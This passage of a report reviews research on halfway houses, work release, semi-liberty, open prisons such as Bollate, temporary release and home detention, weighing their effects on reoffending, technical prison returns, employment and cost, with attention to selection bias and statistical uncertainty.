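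Now suppose there are 100 low-risk residents, of whom 20 will reoffend. Only ten fail to finish, and five of those reoffend, which leaves 15 reoffenders among the 90 who finish. The reoffending rate appears to fall from 20 percent to 17. A house that has no effect on either group therefore seems to lower reoffending by 13 points for high-risk people and 3 for low-risk people, because more high-risk people drop out. But this bias makes every programme look better, so it cannot explain why some low-risk people did worse than their comparison group.

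Lee's Iowa results suggest the opposite for low-risk people. In his appendix, he repeated the case-manager comparison for each of the state's three risk groups. The table shows the effect on returns to prison for new crimes within three years.

| Iowa's risk group | People | Returned for a new crime | Estimated effect of the halfway house | Standard error | First-stage F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
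| Low | 3,018 | 28.4% | −21.3 points | 8.0 | 89.2 |
| Moderate | 2,409 | 25.9% | +23.4 points | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| High | 1,843 | 32.0% | −12.0 points | 17.6 | 6.5 |

For low-risk people, the 21-point fall in returns for new crimes is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it may have occurred because staff had already sent residents back on technical grounds. Such returns rose by an estimated 11.2 points in this group, so even if every extra one had prevented a return for a new crime, about half of the fall would remain.

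The estimates for the other two groups are too weak to use. The F statistic measures how strongly the choice of case manager affected placement, and economists usually want it to be well above 10. It was barely above 10 for the moderate-risk group and below 10 for the high-risk group, perhaps because managers tended to agree about those people. When the choice of manager has so little effect on placement, chance variation in the data can produce large errors. Even by the ordinary margin of error, the effect on high-risk people could be anything from a fall of 47 points to a rise of 23.

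Lee's results challenge the claim that halfway houses make low-risk people commit more crime, but they cannot show whether high-risk people benefit. Iowa's low-risk group also may not resemble Ohio's, because so many of its members returned to prison. Over three years, 47.2 percent did, compared with 45.9 percent of the high-risk group. The low-risk group had fewer returns for new crimes but more for technical violations.

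A halfway house can also burden low-risk people without making them more likely to reoffend. The John Howard Society of Canada notes that about 90 percent of Canadians on day parole, the halfway-house stage, complete it successfully. Yet most parolees, including those with the lowest risk, must spend at least a few months in a house. Someone who would not have reoffended anyway spends those months under curfew, unable to be with his family in the evenings.

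### Why more residents go back

Closer surveillance best explains the rise in technical returns. In Iowa, the rise was largest in the first six months, when most residents would still have been living in the house. In Pennsylvania, residents went back to prison more often without being arrested more often. Research on parole also supports this explanation. The Cato Institute's *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* describes a reform that reduced supervision. Fewer people had their parole revoked, and the researchers detected no change in new felony charges, felony convictions or returns to prison for new crimes in the first 15 months after release. If the extra supervision had been preventing much crime, these measures should have risen after the reform.

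Surveillance may lead to more recorded violations because staff notice more of them or because residents have more rules to break, but the studies do not separate the two. A man who comes home at eleven after drinking two beers has broken no law and may not have violated ordinary parole, but he may have broken two halfway house rules. Better detection would at least tell officials something about his conduct, whereas extra rules may create failures that have little to do with crime.

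Residents' influence on one another is a less convincing explanation for most returns. Lee found no sign that larger houses produce more new crimes, as they should if mixing people with criminal records were the main problem. In houses with more than 105 residents, returns for new crimes were an estimated 8.5 points lower than on parole, although this could be chance. Technical returns rose by 30.1 points in the largest houses and by 17.5 in the smallest, but the margins of error are too wide to show that size made the difference.

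A randomised trial also suggests that former prisoners can live together without harming one another. *Recovery housing for substance use disorder*, a review of research on homes for people giving up drink and drugs, describes the trial. Jason and colleagues randomly assigned former prisoners leaving addiction treatment to Oxford Houses, which residents run themselves, to a therapeutic community with trained staff, or to usual care. After two years, 66 percent of the Oxford House group had stayed continuously off alcohol, compared with 40 percent in the therapeutic community and 49 percent in usual care.

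The Oxford House group also worked about 11 paid days a month, compared with 6 for the therapeutic community group, and earned roughly twice as much. Most of the financial benefit came from savings on legal costs. The groups did not differ in the number of days on which they drank. The participants had entered addiction treatment, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen if a parole board ordered reluctant prisoners into such homes. But the trial weakens the argument that staffed halfway houses fail because residents live with other former prisoners.

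Programme quality probably matters, but researchers know less about its effects than the wide variation in results between houses might suggest. Latessa, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2009), in *Community Corrections Centers, Parolees, and Recidivism*, tried to identify what effective centres in Pennsylvania had in common. Gibbs and colleagues' review of supported accommodation, discussed earlier, found that training in life skills or a trade, and help with addiction or mental health, seemed to improve criminal justice outcomes. Most of their evidence came from studies that looked at people at one point in time. Houses that offer good training may also have better managers or choose easier residents, which could also explain the better outcomes.

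Selection can bias the results in either direction. The weaker studies in the first Wong review probably made halfway houses look better than they were, while the Pennsylvania centres may have looked worse than they were because they took people with nowhere else to go. Selection cannot easily explain the rise in technical returns that Lee found, because prisoners were assigned to managers by chance.

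Lee says the United States spends more than a billion dollars a year on these houses, and he favours less supervision where possible. A state could act on his findings without closing houses by punishing most technical violations with the loss of a weekend pass instead of prison. In Iowa that could remove most of the measured increase in returns to prison, but not the rise in violent crime, and the state would still be paying for houses that have not been shown to reduce crime overall.

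## Whether work release leads to jobs and less crime

Two trials from the 1970s randomly assigned people to work release, and neither found that it reduced reoffending. *Work Release and Recidivism* (Waldo and Chiricos, 1977) compared 188 Florida prisoners assigned to work release with 93 in a control group, using interviews after release, state prison files and FBI arrest records. The two groups showed no appreciable difference on any of 18 measures of recidivism, and people who spent longer on work release did not consistently do better.

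Lamb and Goertzel published the other trial, of a Californian jail programme, in 1974. *An Outcome Evaluation of a Prison Work Release Program* (Duwe, 2014) reports that the jail programme's participants returned to custody as often as the control group but were more likely to have jobs.

The Florida trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If about half of each group had reoffended, chance alone could easily have shifted the difference between them by 12 percentage points in either direction. Waldo and Chiricos would probably have missed a rise or fall of three or four points caused by the programme.

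### A partly random trial in Seattle

*Work Release* (Turner and Petersilia, 1996) examined Washington State's programme in two ways in the 1990s. Prisoners could spend their last four to six months in a privately run residence, where they had to hold a job, keep a curfew, take drug tests and pay about $10 a day for board.

They examined statewide records of 2,452 men released in 1990, 965 of whom had been on work release. Of those 965, 56 percent finished without a recorded breach, 13.5 percent broke a rule but stayed, and 30 percent went back to prison. Of the 290 men sent back, 58 percent had broken programme rules, for instance by drinking or missing curfew, 35 percent had possessed drugs, and fewer than 4 percent, or about ten men, had committed a new crime. None of the 965 committed a violent felony while on work release. The programme therefore posed little danger to the public while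 the men were on it, but these records cannot show whether it changed what they did afterwards.

Turner and Petersilia planned a randomised experiment on work release in Seattle. Of every ten eligible prisoners, one would go to work release, one would stay in prison until his term ended, and eight would remain on the ordinary waiting list. Too few prisoners applied, and after a year the researchers had randomly assigned only 125. They added 48 people from the waiting list to the work-release group. They also added 45 people to the control group who had missed out on work release, mostly because their terms ended before the paperwork was complete or a bed came free. Of the final 218 people, 57 percent had been randomly assigned.

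The two groups differed somewhat. People in the control group had an average of 7.2 earlier arrests, against 4.5 in the work-release group, and 16 percent of them were in prison for a sex offence, against 2 percent. The table shows outcomes in the year after assignment.

| | Work-release group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule on work release | 58.0% | 4.7% |
| Sent back to prison for a breach | 25.9% | 1.0% |
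| Arrested while on work release | 2.7% | 0% |
| Arrested after release | 22.3% | 30.2% |
| Returned to prison for any reason | 29.5% | 5.7% |

(Some of the control group got onto work release anyway, which is why a few of them broke its rules.)

The arrest rate after release was lower, but the study included so few people that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 4. When the researchers adjusted for earlier arrests and other differences, the effect was still too uncertain to tell whether it was a fall or a rise.

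The difference in returns to prison is far too large to be chance, but it is partly a result of how the groups were compared. Men in the control group who broke a rule during their last months in prison could not be sent back because they were still there. Thirty percent of the control group broke prison rules during the year, against 12 percent of the work-release group. Counting breaches in and outside prison, the work-release group was about twice as likely to have one (67 percent against 34), a much smaller gap than the one in returns.

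### Larger studies without random assignment

Three later studies had thousands of participants but did not randomly assign them to work release. Washington's legislature ordered the first, *Does Participation in Washington's Work Release Facilities Reduce Recidivism?* (2007), from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy. Duwe, research director of Minnesota's prison service, studied a programme that lets people out of prison two to eight months early if they work and live in a jail or supervised residence. Bales, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Prison Work Release Programs*, again examined Florida, using records of more than 43,000 releases.

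| | Washington | Minnesota | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of release | 1998–2003 | 2007–2010 | 2004–2011 |
| Participants | 11,413 | 1,785 | 27,463 |
| Comparison group | 3,913 | 1,785 | 15,911 |
| New crimes | 58% reconvicted within three years, against 61% | 60.7% rearrested, against 64.1% | Odds of arrest within three years 9% lower |
| Technical returns | Not measured | 42.5%, against 29.2% | Not reported separately |
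| Employment | Not measured | 84% had a job within two years, against 45% | 64% had a job soon after release, against 30% |

All three studies found slightly less new crime among participants. In Washington, the difference was clear only when the institute included misdemeanours. For felonies alone, the rates were 45 percent for participants and 47 percent for non-participants, a gap that could be due to chance. For violent felonies, the rate was 10 percent in both groups. In Minnesota, participants also had fewer reconvictions and fewer new prison sentences.

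Selection bias could produce differences this small. The Washington comparison avoids one form of it by excluding prisoners who refused work release from both groups. The state raises the security level of anyone who refuses, and the institute included only people at the lowest level. But each residence had its own rules about whom to accept, and the researchers could not see all of these. The institute warned that any remaining bias would make work release look better than it was.

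Prisoners in Minnesota had to apply for work release. Duwe used 22 recorded characteristics to estimate each prisoner's chance of going to work release, then paired each participant with a non-participant whose chance was similar. A participant could still be paired with someone who had never applied and was less interested in working or following rules.

The Florida study has a more obvious weakness. Bales and colleagues counted only people who completed work release. This excluded those who failed, but similar people were not removed from the comparison group, most of whom had missed out because the centres had no beds. Failure is common. *Evaluation: Florida Work Release*, a summary of an older study, reports that 458 of 690 participants finished.

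The 2005 study of Ohio's residential programmes also counted only finishers, and this flaw could account for the whole reduction that Bales and colleagues found. Suppose work release has no effect, and 60 of every 100 people are arrested with or without it. If 24 of every 100 participants fail the programme, and 18 of those 24 are arrested, then 42 of the 76 finishers are arrested. A study of finishers would report odds of arrest 18 percent lower than the comparison group's, about twice the reduction that Bales and colleagues found. Their result is therefore weak evidence that work release prevents crime, despite the large sample.

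### Why the trials and the larger studies differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differ in size. The early Florida trial and the Seattle experiment could detect only large effects, and the bigger studies found small ones. A trial would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 61 to 58 percent. All these results are consistent with either a true reduction of three percentage points or no reduction.

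Some evidence suggests that the small benefit comes from selection. Bales and colleagues cite a 1982 review of ten studies, in which Katz and Decker found that studies with better methods reported smaller effects. In the Washington institute's survey of rigorous earlier research, the only fully randomised study, the Florida trial, was also the only one that did not favour work release.

Changes in the labour market may matter too, though nobody has isolated their effect. The Minnesota study and the later Florida one both span the recession of 2007 to 2009. Leaving custody with a job could be a bigger advantage when employers are hiring few people with criminal records. Location may matter for the same reason. Four of Washington's residences had clearly lower felony reconviction rates than the comparison group, and one had a higher rate. State officials noted that the residences with better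 results tended to be in cities and the others in rural areas, but the institute had no employment data to test whether jobs explained the difference.

Help given to the control group can also shrink the measured difference between groups. In Seattle, the control group spent an average of 95 days in pre-release facilities, where prisoners prepare for life outside, compared with 48 days for the work-release group. If that preparation helped them, the experiment understated the effect of work release compared with ordinary prison. This is less likely to explain why the trials' results differ from those of the larger studies, because most people in the larger studies' comparison groups also had access to whatever help their prisons offered.

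### Jobs after work release

Work release has a much larger effect on employment than on crime, and the randomized trial in a Californian jail provides some evidence for the employment effect. In Minnesota, Duwe followed participants and a comparison group for two years. Participants worked an average of 834 hours and earned $9,437, while the comparison group worked 337 hours and earned $4,576. Hourly pay was almost the same in both groups, at just under $15.

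Work release participants were roughly twice as likely to work in both Minnesota and Florida. Duwe writes that they were eight times more likely to find a job in Minnesota, and Bales and colleagues say more than six times in Florida, but both figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate differences when the outcome is common. Even in Minnesota, 834 hours over two years is only eight hours a week, averaged over people with and without jobs. Work release moved more people into work, but most did not get steady full-time jobs.

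Duwe also does not make clear when the two years begin. If they begin when a participant moves from prison to the work-release residence, the period includes the job the programme required him to hold. He would count as employed even if he lost that job the day he went home.

Motivation may also explain part of the Minnesota difference. Duwe matched people on education, discipline in prison, visits and much else, but he had no separate measure of whether they had worked before prison. A man who has always worked is more likely to apply for work release and more likely to find a job without it.

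The Florida study is better on both points. Bales and colleagues accounted for whether people had worked just before prison, and they measured employment in the first full calendar quarter after release, when participants no longer had to work to avoid being sent back to prison. Participants still had a large advantage in employment, but the comparison again excludes anyone who failed work release, perhaps because they lost their job.

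However, one quarter is a short time, and the gains from MDRC's temporary jobs soon faded. A work-release job, unlike those, is with an ordinary employer, who can keep the person on after his sentence ends. In Seattle, where most first jobs were in restaurants or construction, more than half the participants were still in their first job when they left work release or when the researchers last checked their files. That makes a lasting gain more plausible, but it does not show how many still had the job a year later.

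Other research on earnings has a similar problem. Jung (2014) found that people who spent longer on work release earned more afterwards. Bales and colleagues point out that the extra time may have helped them earn more, or those who stayed longest may already have been better workers.

### Whether the jobs reduce crime

Many supporters expect work release to reduce crime because a person with a lawful wage has less need to steal. If they are right, work release should help people who committed crimes for money more than people who committed them in anger. A job does little, for example, about Owen's drinking or his violence towards partners.

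The economist Jillian Berk found that work release reduced reoffending only among people convicted of crimes that produce income, as expected if it works by helping people find jobs. This is better evidence for that explanation than a lower overall reoffending rate would be, because general advantages such as a supportive family should also help people convicted of assault.

The later Florida study partly supports this. Employment rose by broadly similar amounts whatever crime people had committed, but recidivism fell most among burglars, who were likely to have offended for money. Burglars also had higher than average recidivism, so it had more room to fall.

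Washington's results fit too, in that the institute found fewer convictions overall but no change in violent felonies.

For other groups in the Florida data, larger employment gains did not coincide with larger reductions in recidivism. Women gained more than men in employment, but men had the larger reduction in recidivism. The oldest prisoners had the largest employment gain of any age group, but recidivism fell most among those aged 25 to 39. Women and older people offend less in general, which could hide a benefit to them.

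In Seattle the pattern was the opposite. After release, police arrested three people from the work-release group and nine from the control group for assault. For theft, they arrested eight from the work-release group and four from the control group. These numbers don't support Berk's finding, but they are far too small to overturn it.

For every 100 participants in Minnesota, about 40 more found work than in the comparison group, and between three and four fewer were arrested. Even if the jobs caused the whole fall in arrests, the connection was weak, because roughly twelve extra people had to find work for each one who avoided arrest. Many of those who gained jobs would presumably not have been arrested anyway, and others went on offending while they worked.

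Duwe suggests that employment has only a moderate influence on reoffending and that participants rarely get help with anything else. They work or look for work all day, and the residences offer little beyond a bed and surveillance. David Weisburd and colleagues, writing about Israel in 2017, argued for combining work release with other help. Bales and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Cheliotis, who found work release more promising when people also took part in a therapeutic community. A person who steals to buy drugs may spend his wages on them, so whether a job reduces his offending could depend on treatment.

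### More rule breaches, slightly fewer crimes

Work release participants in Minnesota had fewer arrests, fewer convictions and more work than the comparison group, but far more of them returned to prison for technical violations. At any given time, their risk of a technical return was about 76 percent higher, while their risk of rearrest was 16 percent lower. Lee's study of Iowa's halfway houses and Washington's Seattle experiment found the same pattern, although the difference in arrests in Seattle could be due to chance.

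In Minnesota, work release participants committed slightly fewer recorded crimes than the comparison group, but officials imprisoned more of them for breaking rules. A single recidivism figure would hide this. Nineteen percent of participants returned to prison with a new sentence and 42.5 percent for a technical violation, which makes 61.5 percent if nobody did both. The same sum for the comparison group is 51.6 percent. Counting only returns to prison could therefore suggest that work release raised recidivism by about ten percentage points, while counting only arrests could suggest that it lowered recidivism by three.

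As in Iowa, some of the fall in crime may have occurred only because people were already back in prison. To allow for this, Duwe subtracted the time people spent back in prison from the period in which they could have been arrested, and accounted for how often they had been sent back. The reductions in new crime remained. The adjustment is imperfect, since staff may have sent people back during the weeks when they were most likely to offend, but time back in prison alone does not seem to explain the result.

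Duwe does not separate technical returns during work release from those after it. Twenty-four percent of Minnesota's participants failed work release and went back to prison, nearly half of them within 60 days. If Duwe's figure for technical returns includes these failures, they could account for the entire 13-point gap. In that case, participants who finished would have had no more technical returns than anyone else, and the gap would be due to the rules of the residence rather than how people behaved after they left.

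This uncertainty helps explain why the Florida results look different. Bales and colleagues found only a slight increase in returns to prison, which was clear only in the first year. But they left out everyone who failed work release. Technical violations were also less likely to appear in their figures, because about two-thirds of people leaving Florida's prisons are not supervised after release and have no conditions to violate.

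### What work release costs

A work-release bed usually costs less per day than a prison bed, but returning people to prison when they fail uses up much of the saving. In Turner and Petersilia's study, a work-release bed cost about $48 a day and a prison bed about $69. The Seattle work-release group spent an average of 29 days back in prison after first moving to the residence, compared with 3 days for the control group after release. Over the sentence and the follow-up year, the state spent $25,883 per person in the work-release group and $25,494 per person in the control group.

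Turner and Petersilia's statewide comparison found that work release cost about $4,000 less per person. Bales and colleagues repeat that figure as evidence of savings, but Turner and Petersilia had warned against relying on it. Men who did not go to work release had committed more serious crimes on average, so they would have served longer and cost more anyway.

The Washington institute also found that work release cost about $600 more per person than leaving people in prison. It still judged the programme worthwhile because it expected about $2,300 in benefits from less crime, shared almost equally between victims and taxpayers. That estimate depends on the small fall in felonies, which could be due to chance. The institute halved the measured effect to allow for the study's weaknesses, but if work release doesn't reduce crime, the state pays the extra $600 without getting those benefits.

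Duwe's estimate for Minnesota adds up several gains and one large loss.

| | Effect for all 1,785 participants |
|---|---|
| Cheaper beds during work release | $1.54 million saved |
| Extra state income tax | $0.46 million gained |
| More time in prison for technical violations | $3.50 million lost |
| Fewer new crimes | $2.75 million saved |
| Total | $1.25 million saved, or about $700 each |

The saving from less crime includes victims' losses and lost productivity as well as spending on police, courts and prisons. Without that saving, work release would have cost about $1.5 million more than it saved. The tax figure is probably too high, because Duwe assumed that people claimed no deductions. Returns to prison for technical violations matter most, because they cost more than the combined gain from cheaper beds and extra tax.

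Work release in Florida costs $29.73 a person per day, compared with $43.03 in the state's other prisons. Much of the gap arises because prisoners on work release pay up to 55 percent of their earnings towards their keep, which moves part of the cost from the state to them. The figure for other prisons is also an average that includes people in higher security, who need more staff than those considered safe enough to work outside.

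## What open prisons, temporary release and semi-liberty show

Work release reduced crime only slightly, if at all, even though most participants would otherwise have stayed in prison. Partial freedom should have its best results when the alternative is an ordinary prison, because a prisoner who goes out to work for the day, or moves to a prison where the cell doors stay open, gives up very little. A halfway-house resident, by contrast, has less liberty than someone on parole. Some studies of semi-liberty and open prisons report larger gains, and the best of them, from Italy, comes close to random assignment.

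### Semi-liberty in place of a short sentence

When a French court gives someone a short prison sentence but lets them leave free, a second judge, who specialises in how people serve their sentences, decides between prison and alternatives such as semi-liberty. People in semi-liberty spend nights and weekends in a special centre or a separate part of a prison. Anyone who breaks the rules will very probably finish the sentence in an ordinary prison.

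*Prison, Semi-Liberty and Recidivism* (Monnery, Wolff and Henneguelle, 2019) covers 1,445 people who were eligible for semi-liberty and finished their sentences between June and December 2002. Of these, 353 had served the whole sentence in semi-liberty and 1,092 had served it in prison. The sentences averaged four to five months. Over the next five years or so, 49 percent of the semi-liberty group committed a new crime that led to a conviction, compared with 64 percent of the prison group.

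Judges had clearly chosen people with better prospects. Almost half the semi-liberty group had no earlier conviction, compared with 29 percent of the prison group. Monnery and colleagues therefore matched people of similar age, education, offence and criminal record, using eight versions of the method. On average, reoffending in the semi-liberty group was 17.7 percentage points lower after one year, 11.8 points lower after three and 8.7 points lower after five. The difference roughly halved between the first and fifth years, so semi-liberty may have only delayed some crimes. For crimes that led to a new prison sentence, the difference stayed between 8 and 10 points.

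Monnery and colleagues could not match people on unrecorded traits that a judge noticed at a hearing, such as impulsiveness, so they calculated how strong the effect of such a trait would have to be to explain their result.

They began with a Cox model, which compares how quickly people in each group reoffend among those who have not yet done so. It gave semi-liberty an effect of −0.38 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^(−0.38) is about 0.68, the semi-liberty group reoffended at a rate about 32 percent lower than similar people in the prison group. The researchers then gave everyone an invented score for a trait such as impulsiveness and ran the model again. They varied two things: how much a rise of one standard deviation in the score increased reoffending (α), and how many standard deviations higher the average score was in the prison group (μ). They did this 500 times for each combination,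 and the results follow a simple rule:

corrected effect ≈ −0.38 + (α × μ)

Criminal record is a useful guide for choosing these numbers, because judges rely on it and it predicts reoffending well. In this sample its α was about 0.29 and its μ about 0.34. A hidden trait that strong would add about 0.10 to the estimate, leaving −0.28, or a rate 24 percent lower. An effect of that size is on the borderline of what chance could produce. In the most extreme case tested, with α at 0.3 and μ at 0.5, the rate was still 21 percent lower, but the margin of error ran from 41 percent lower to 6 percent higher. To remove the estimated effect entirely with α at 0.3, the two groups would have to differ on the hidden trait by about 1.3 standard deviations, nearly four times their difference in criminal record.

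This makes it hard to argue that selection explains the whole French result, but the true reduction could be much smaller than 32 percent. When the researchers reweighted the prison group so that its recorded traits matched those of the semi-liberty group, the reduction was 22 percent. An unrecorded trait with as much influence as criminal record would cut that to about 14 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The finding on new prison sentences is weaker still, because almost any unrecorded trait would make it uncertain.

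The study also seems to leave out people who started in semi-liberty and finished in prison, because it compares people who served their whole sentence in semi-liberty with people who served it all in prison. If judges sent one person in ten back to prison and 80 percent of them reoffended, the reoffending rate for everyone who started in semi-liberty would be 52 percent instead of 49.

In an earlier French study, *The determinants of recidivism among ex-prisoners*, however, Monnery (2013) followed people released in 1996 and 1997 and doubted that semi-liberty prevented recidivism. He examined many influences on reoffending at once, so the later study is a more careful test of semi-liberty.

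France could put more people in semi-liberty without building anything. In January 2019 its prisons held about 70,000 people in 59,000 places, while most semi-liberty centres had free places and the average centre was 62 percent full. But the extra residents would be people judges now send to prison, and they might benefit less than the people judges already choose for semi-liberty. The results are also weak evidence about someone like Martin, who has already spent years in prison, because everyone in the semi-liberty group avoided prison altogether for that sentence.

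### More months in an open prison

Bollate, a prison for about 1,000 people near Milan, opened at the end of 2000. It has walls, so it is less open than the English prisons that parole panels use to test people. But its cells stay open for 10 to 12 hours a day, while prisoners in most nearby prisons spend about four hours outside their cells. Bollate's prisoners move around with electronic badges, study, and learn trades from outside employers. They also elect representatives who have some say over food and furniture. About 5 percent of the prisoners go out to work.

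Bollate's managers normally screen applicants for people likely to respond to what the prison offers. The rate of return to prison among those they selected was 12 percentage points lower than among those who arrived without screening. Comparing the selected residents with ordinary prisoners would therefore make Bollate look more effective than it is.

Mastrobuoni and Terlizzese (2021), in *Leave the Door Open?*, avoided this problem by concentrating on 1,553 Italian men who had not gone through the screening. The regional prison office had moved them to Bollate because other prisons were overcrowded. It periodically let a crowded prison transfer a set number of men, and that prison took them from a list in order of first conviction date. Neither Bollate nor the sending prison could choose who went or when, although age and addiction sometimes changed the order because Bollate housed some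 groups separately.

Suppose Luca and Paolo each start a two-year sentence in the same crowded prison and join the waiting list for Bollate, an open prison. The list is short when Luca joins, so he moves after six months and spends 18 months at Bollate. It is long when Paolo joins, so he moves after 18 months and spends six months there. Both serve two years, but Luca spends one more year in an open prison and one less in a closed one. If the waiting list is the only reason for this difference, comparing many such men shows the effect of replacing time in a closed prison with time in an open one.

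Mastrobuoni and Terlizzese estimated this with an equation of the form

R = β₀ + β₁O + β₂S + other characteristics

R is whether a man went back to prison within three years of release, O is his time at Bollate and S is his total time served, both in years. Because the equation holds S constant, β₁ measures the effect of replacing a year in a closed prison with a year at Bollate.

Each year that a man was due to spend at Bollate when he arrived reduced his chance of returning to prison by about 6 percentage points, from an average of about 40 percent. The average man was due to stay for about ten months, which implies a benefit of roughly 5 points. About a third of the men left early, and each year due led to only about 0.6 of a year actually spent there. Adjusting for this raises the estimated effect of a full year at Bollate to 10.5 points. This larger estimate applies to men whose time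 there depended on how much of their sentence was left when they arrived, and they may have responded better than others would.

Jobs cannot easily explain all of this. The men from overcrowded prisons rarely worked outside, yet extra time at Bollate reduced their returns to prison by about as much as it did for the screened residents, who worked outside more often. Mastrobuoni and Terlizzese suspect that being trusted with everyday decisions changed the men. They found little evidence that escaping overcrowding or having better-behaved neighbours was responsible, but they could not separate the effect of trust from the prison's other differences.

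Men who had spent most of their sentence at Bollate went back to prison about as often in the first year after release as men who had spent little of it there. The gap grew in the second and third years, but it should have appeared early if Bollate helped mainly by making the first weeks outside easier. In France the gap was widest in the first year and then narrowed, so the two results may not have the same cause.

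Men with little education benefited most. Violent men and those most likely to return to prison benefited much less, so the finding gives little reason to expect that a year at Bollate would change Owen. The study also excluded women, sex offenders and foreign nationals, who made up more than half of Bollate's prisoners.

Other prisons might not get the same results, because Bollate's residents know they can be sent back to a closed prison, and that threat would disappear if every prison ran the same way. But cost need not prevent a wider trial. Bollate spent 65 euros a day per prisoner, against an Italian average of 115, mainly because it needed fewer staff. Of the 9,318 people who spent time there up to 2009, only five escaped, four during day release and one from inside.

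### Days out and nights at home

Temporary release is harder to study, because governors choose both who goes out and how often. *The reoffending impact of increased release of prisoners on Temporary Licence* (Hillier and Mews, 2018) examined 5,879 people who left prison in England and Wales in 2012 or 2013 and had been on temporary release at least once in their last six months inside. About 13 percent of them reoffended within a year, compared with 46 percent of all adults leaving custody. Governors had assessed them as suitable for temporary release, so much of that gap probably existed before they first went out.

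For this reason Hillier and Mews, working for the Ministry of Justice, tested whether more temporary releases went with a larger effect, rather than comparing people who had temporary release with people who had none. This method, called dose-response analysis, comes from medical research. The average number of releases was 34 in six months.

Each additional temporary release was associated with 0.5 percent lower odds of reoffending, after adjustment for age, criminal record and other traits. Over 34 releases, that amounts to about 16 percent lower odds. The researchers also matched 1,917 people who had at least 25 releases with the same number who had fewer, and the group with more releases had a reoffending rate 3.1 percentage points lower.

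Overnight release seemed to help more than day release. Each overnight release was associated with 5 percent lower odds of reoffending, or 22 percent lower if it came in the final month before leaving prison. This appears to support giving people more nights at home toward the end of their sentence.

But the largest association over six months, 7 percent, was for "special purpose" releases, most of which were for medical care. Hospital appointments seem unlikely to prevent more crime than nights at home. As Hillier and Mews point out, people who are ill may be less able to reoffend. If poor health can produce a difference of that size, so can a governor's judgement, since governors probably allow the most nights out to the people they trust most. Comparing people who had more releases with those who had fewer doesn't remove this selection. The researchers also had no record of refused applications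 or of how long each release lasted. Their figures predate the tighter rules introduced after people on temporary release committed serious crimes in 2013.

Canadian research has the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because few prisoners there go out alone. *The Impact of Temporary Absences and Work Releases on Community Outcomes* (Helmus and Ternes, 2015) reports that 22 percent of federal prisoners had an escorted absence during their sentence, 4 percent had an unescorted one and 3 percent took part in work release. Participants were less likely to be unemployed after release or to return to custody, whether for a new offence or another reason. These results generally held after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups.

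People who had more absences had better results, and this link was clearest for escorted absences. A man escorted by an officer gets little practice at managing alone, so if these absences help, the benefit must come from something else, such as seeing his family or attending treatment. Staff may instead have given more absences to people who were already likely to do well. Participants were also more likely to get day parole or another early release, which could have affected their later results.

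The Correctional Service of Canada's *Temporary absences reduce returns to custody for aboriginal offenders* (2015) reports similar results for Indigenous prisoners, 34 percent of whom had at least one absence. The Government of Canada's *Unescorted temporary absences* cites an Irish study in which people who had family leave had a recidivism rate about 10 percent lower. It also cites Cheliotis's 2008 review of 14 studies, which concluded that home leave and work release can reduce recidivism. However, the College of Policing's *Release on temporary licence* notes that some of the original studies may not have controlled properly for other influences on the results. The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence because the same kind of selection could have affected all of them.

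### What a 90 percent completion rate can hide

The 90 percent completion rate for Canadian day parole, mentioned earlier, is not proof that day parole works, because it does not show what would have happened to the same people without it. If 88 of every 100 would have got through those months on ordinary parole without being sent back, a 90 percent rate means that day parole helped two more succeed. If 95 would have done so, the same rate means that it caused five more to fail.

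Temporary release can also look more or less risky depending on whether failures are counted per release or per person. In Hillier and Mews's data, prisoners failed on 138 of 197,007 temporary releases, or 0.07 percent, by returning late, breaking a condition or doing something more serious. No one failed more than once, so the failures involved 138 of the 5,879 people released, or 2.3 percent, which is more than 30 times the rate per release. Neither rate measures whether temporary release made anyone less likely to reoffend later.

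### Finishing a sentence at home

Home confinement can replace the last months in prison without requiring a hostel bed. England and Wales introduced Home Detention Curfew in January 1999 to let some prisoners go home early with an electronic tag. The scheme was for people with shorter sentences who seemed less likely to reoffend (Marie, Moreton and Goncalves, *The effect of early release of prisoners on Home Detention Curfew*).

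In the United States, the CARES Act, an emergency pandemic law from 2020, let federal officials allow prisoners to serve more of their sentences at home than the usual limit. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2024) matched people who went home under the law with similar people who did not. After release, 3.7 percent of the first group reoffended or returned to custody, compared with 5.0 percent of the second.

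Both rates are very low, so these people were unlikely to fail either way. The comparison group may also have included people who spent less time in home confinement, which would make this partly a comparison of longer and shorter home confinement. While the CARES Act group were serving their sentences at home, their risk of failure was not clearly different from that of other people in home confinement. The results suggest that longer home confinement did no obvious harm to this group, but they are weaker evidence that it prevented crime.

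Mastrobuoni and Terlizzese describe a stronger comparison with prison, a 2013 study in Argentina by Di Tella and Schargrodsky. Courts there assign cases to judges at random, and the study relied on the fact that some judges use electronic monitoring more than others. People who spent more time on a monitor and less in prison had lower recidivism. Monnery and colleagues cite a French study in which monitoring reduced the probability of reconviction within five years by 10 percent. Both studies tested monitoring as an alternative to prison, so they are better evidence for keeping people out of prison than for sending them home towards the end of a long sentence.

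### Whether the alternative explains the difference

Studies that compare partial freedom with prison mostly favour partial freedom, while those that compare halfway houses with parole mostly do not favour halfway houses. Monnery and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they note that Lee's Iowa study does not show how semi-liberty compares with prison. Because the studies also differ in what they count, their results may not mean that these stages are better than prison and worse than parole.

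| Stage | Alternative | New crime | Returns for breaking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-liberty, France | A short prison sentence | About 9 points fewer reconvicted within five years | Not counted |
| Bollate, Italy | The same time in a closed prison | About 6 points fewer back in prison within three years, per year at Bollate | Not reported separately |
| Work release, Minnesota | More time in prison | About 3 points fewer rearrested | 13 points more |
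| Halfway houses, Iowa | Parole | About 6 points fewer returned for a new crime, possibly by chance | 14 points more |
| Halfway houses, Pennsylvania | Parole at home | 1 point fewer arrested | 9 points more returned for any reason |

None of these studies found a clear overall increase in new crime, whether the alternative was parole or prison. Returns to prison rose in Iowa and Pennsylvania, where the alternative was parole, but Duwe found a similar rise in Minnesota, where the alternative was prison. The choice of alternative therefore cannot be the only reason halfway houses look worse.

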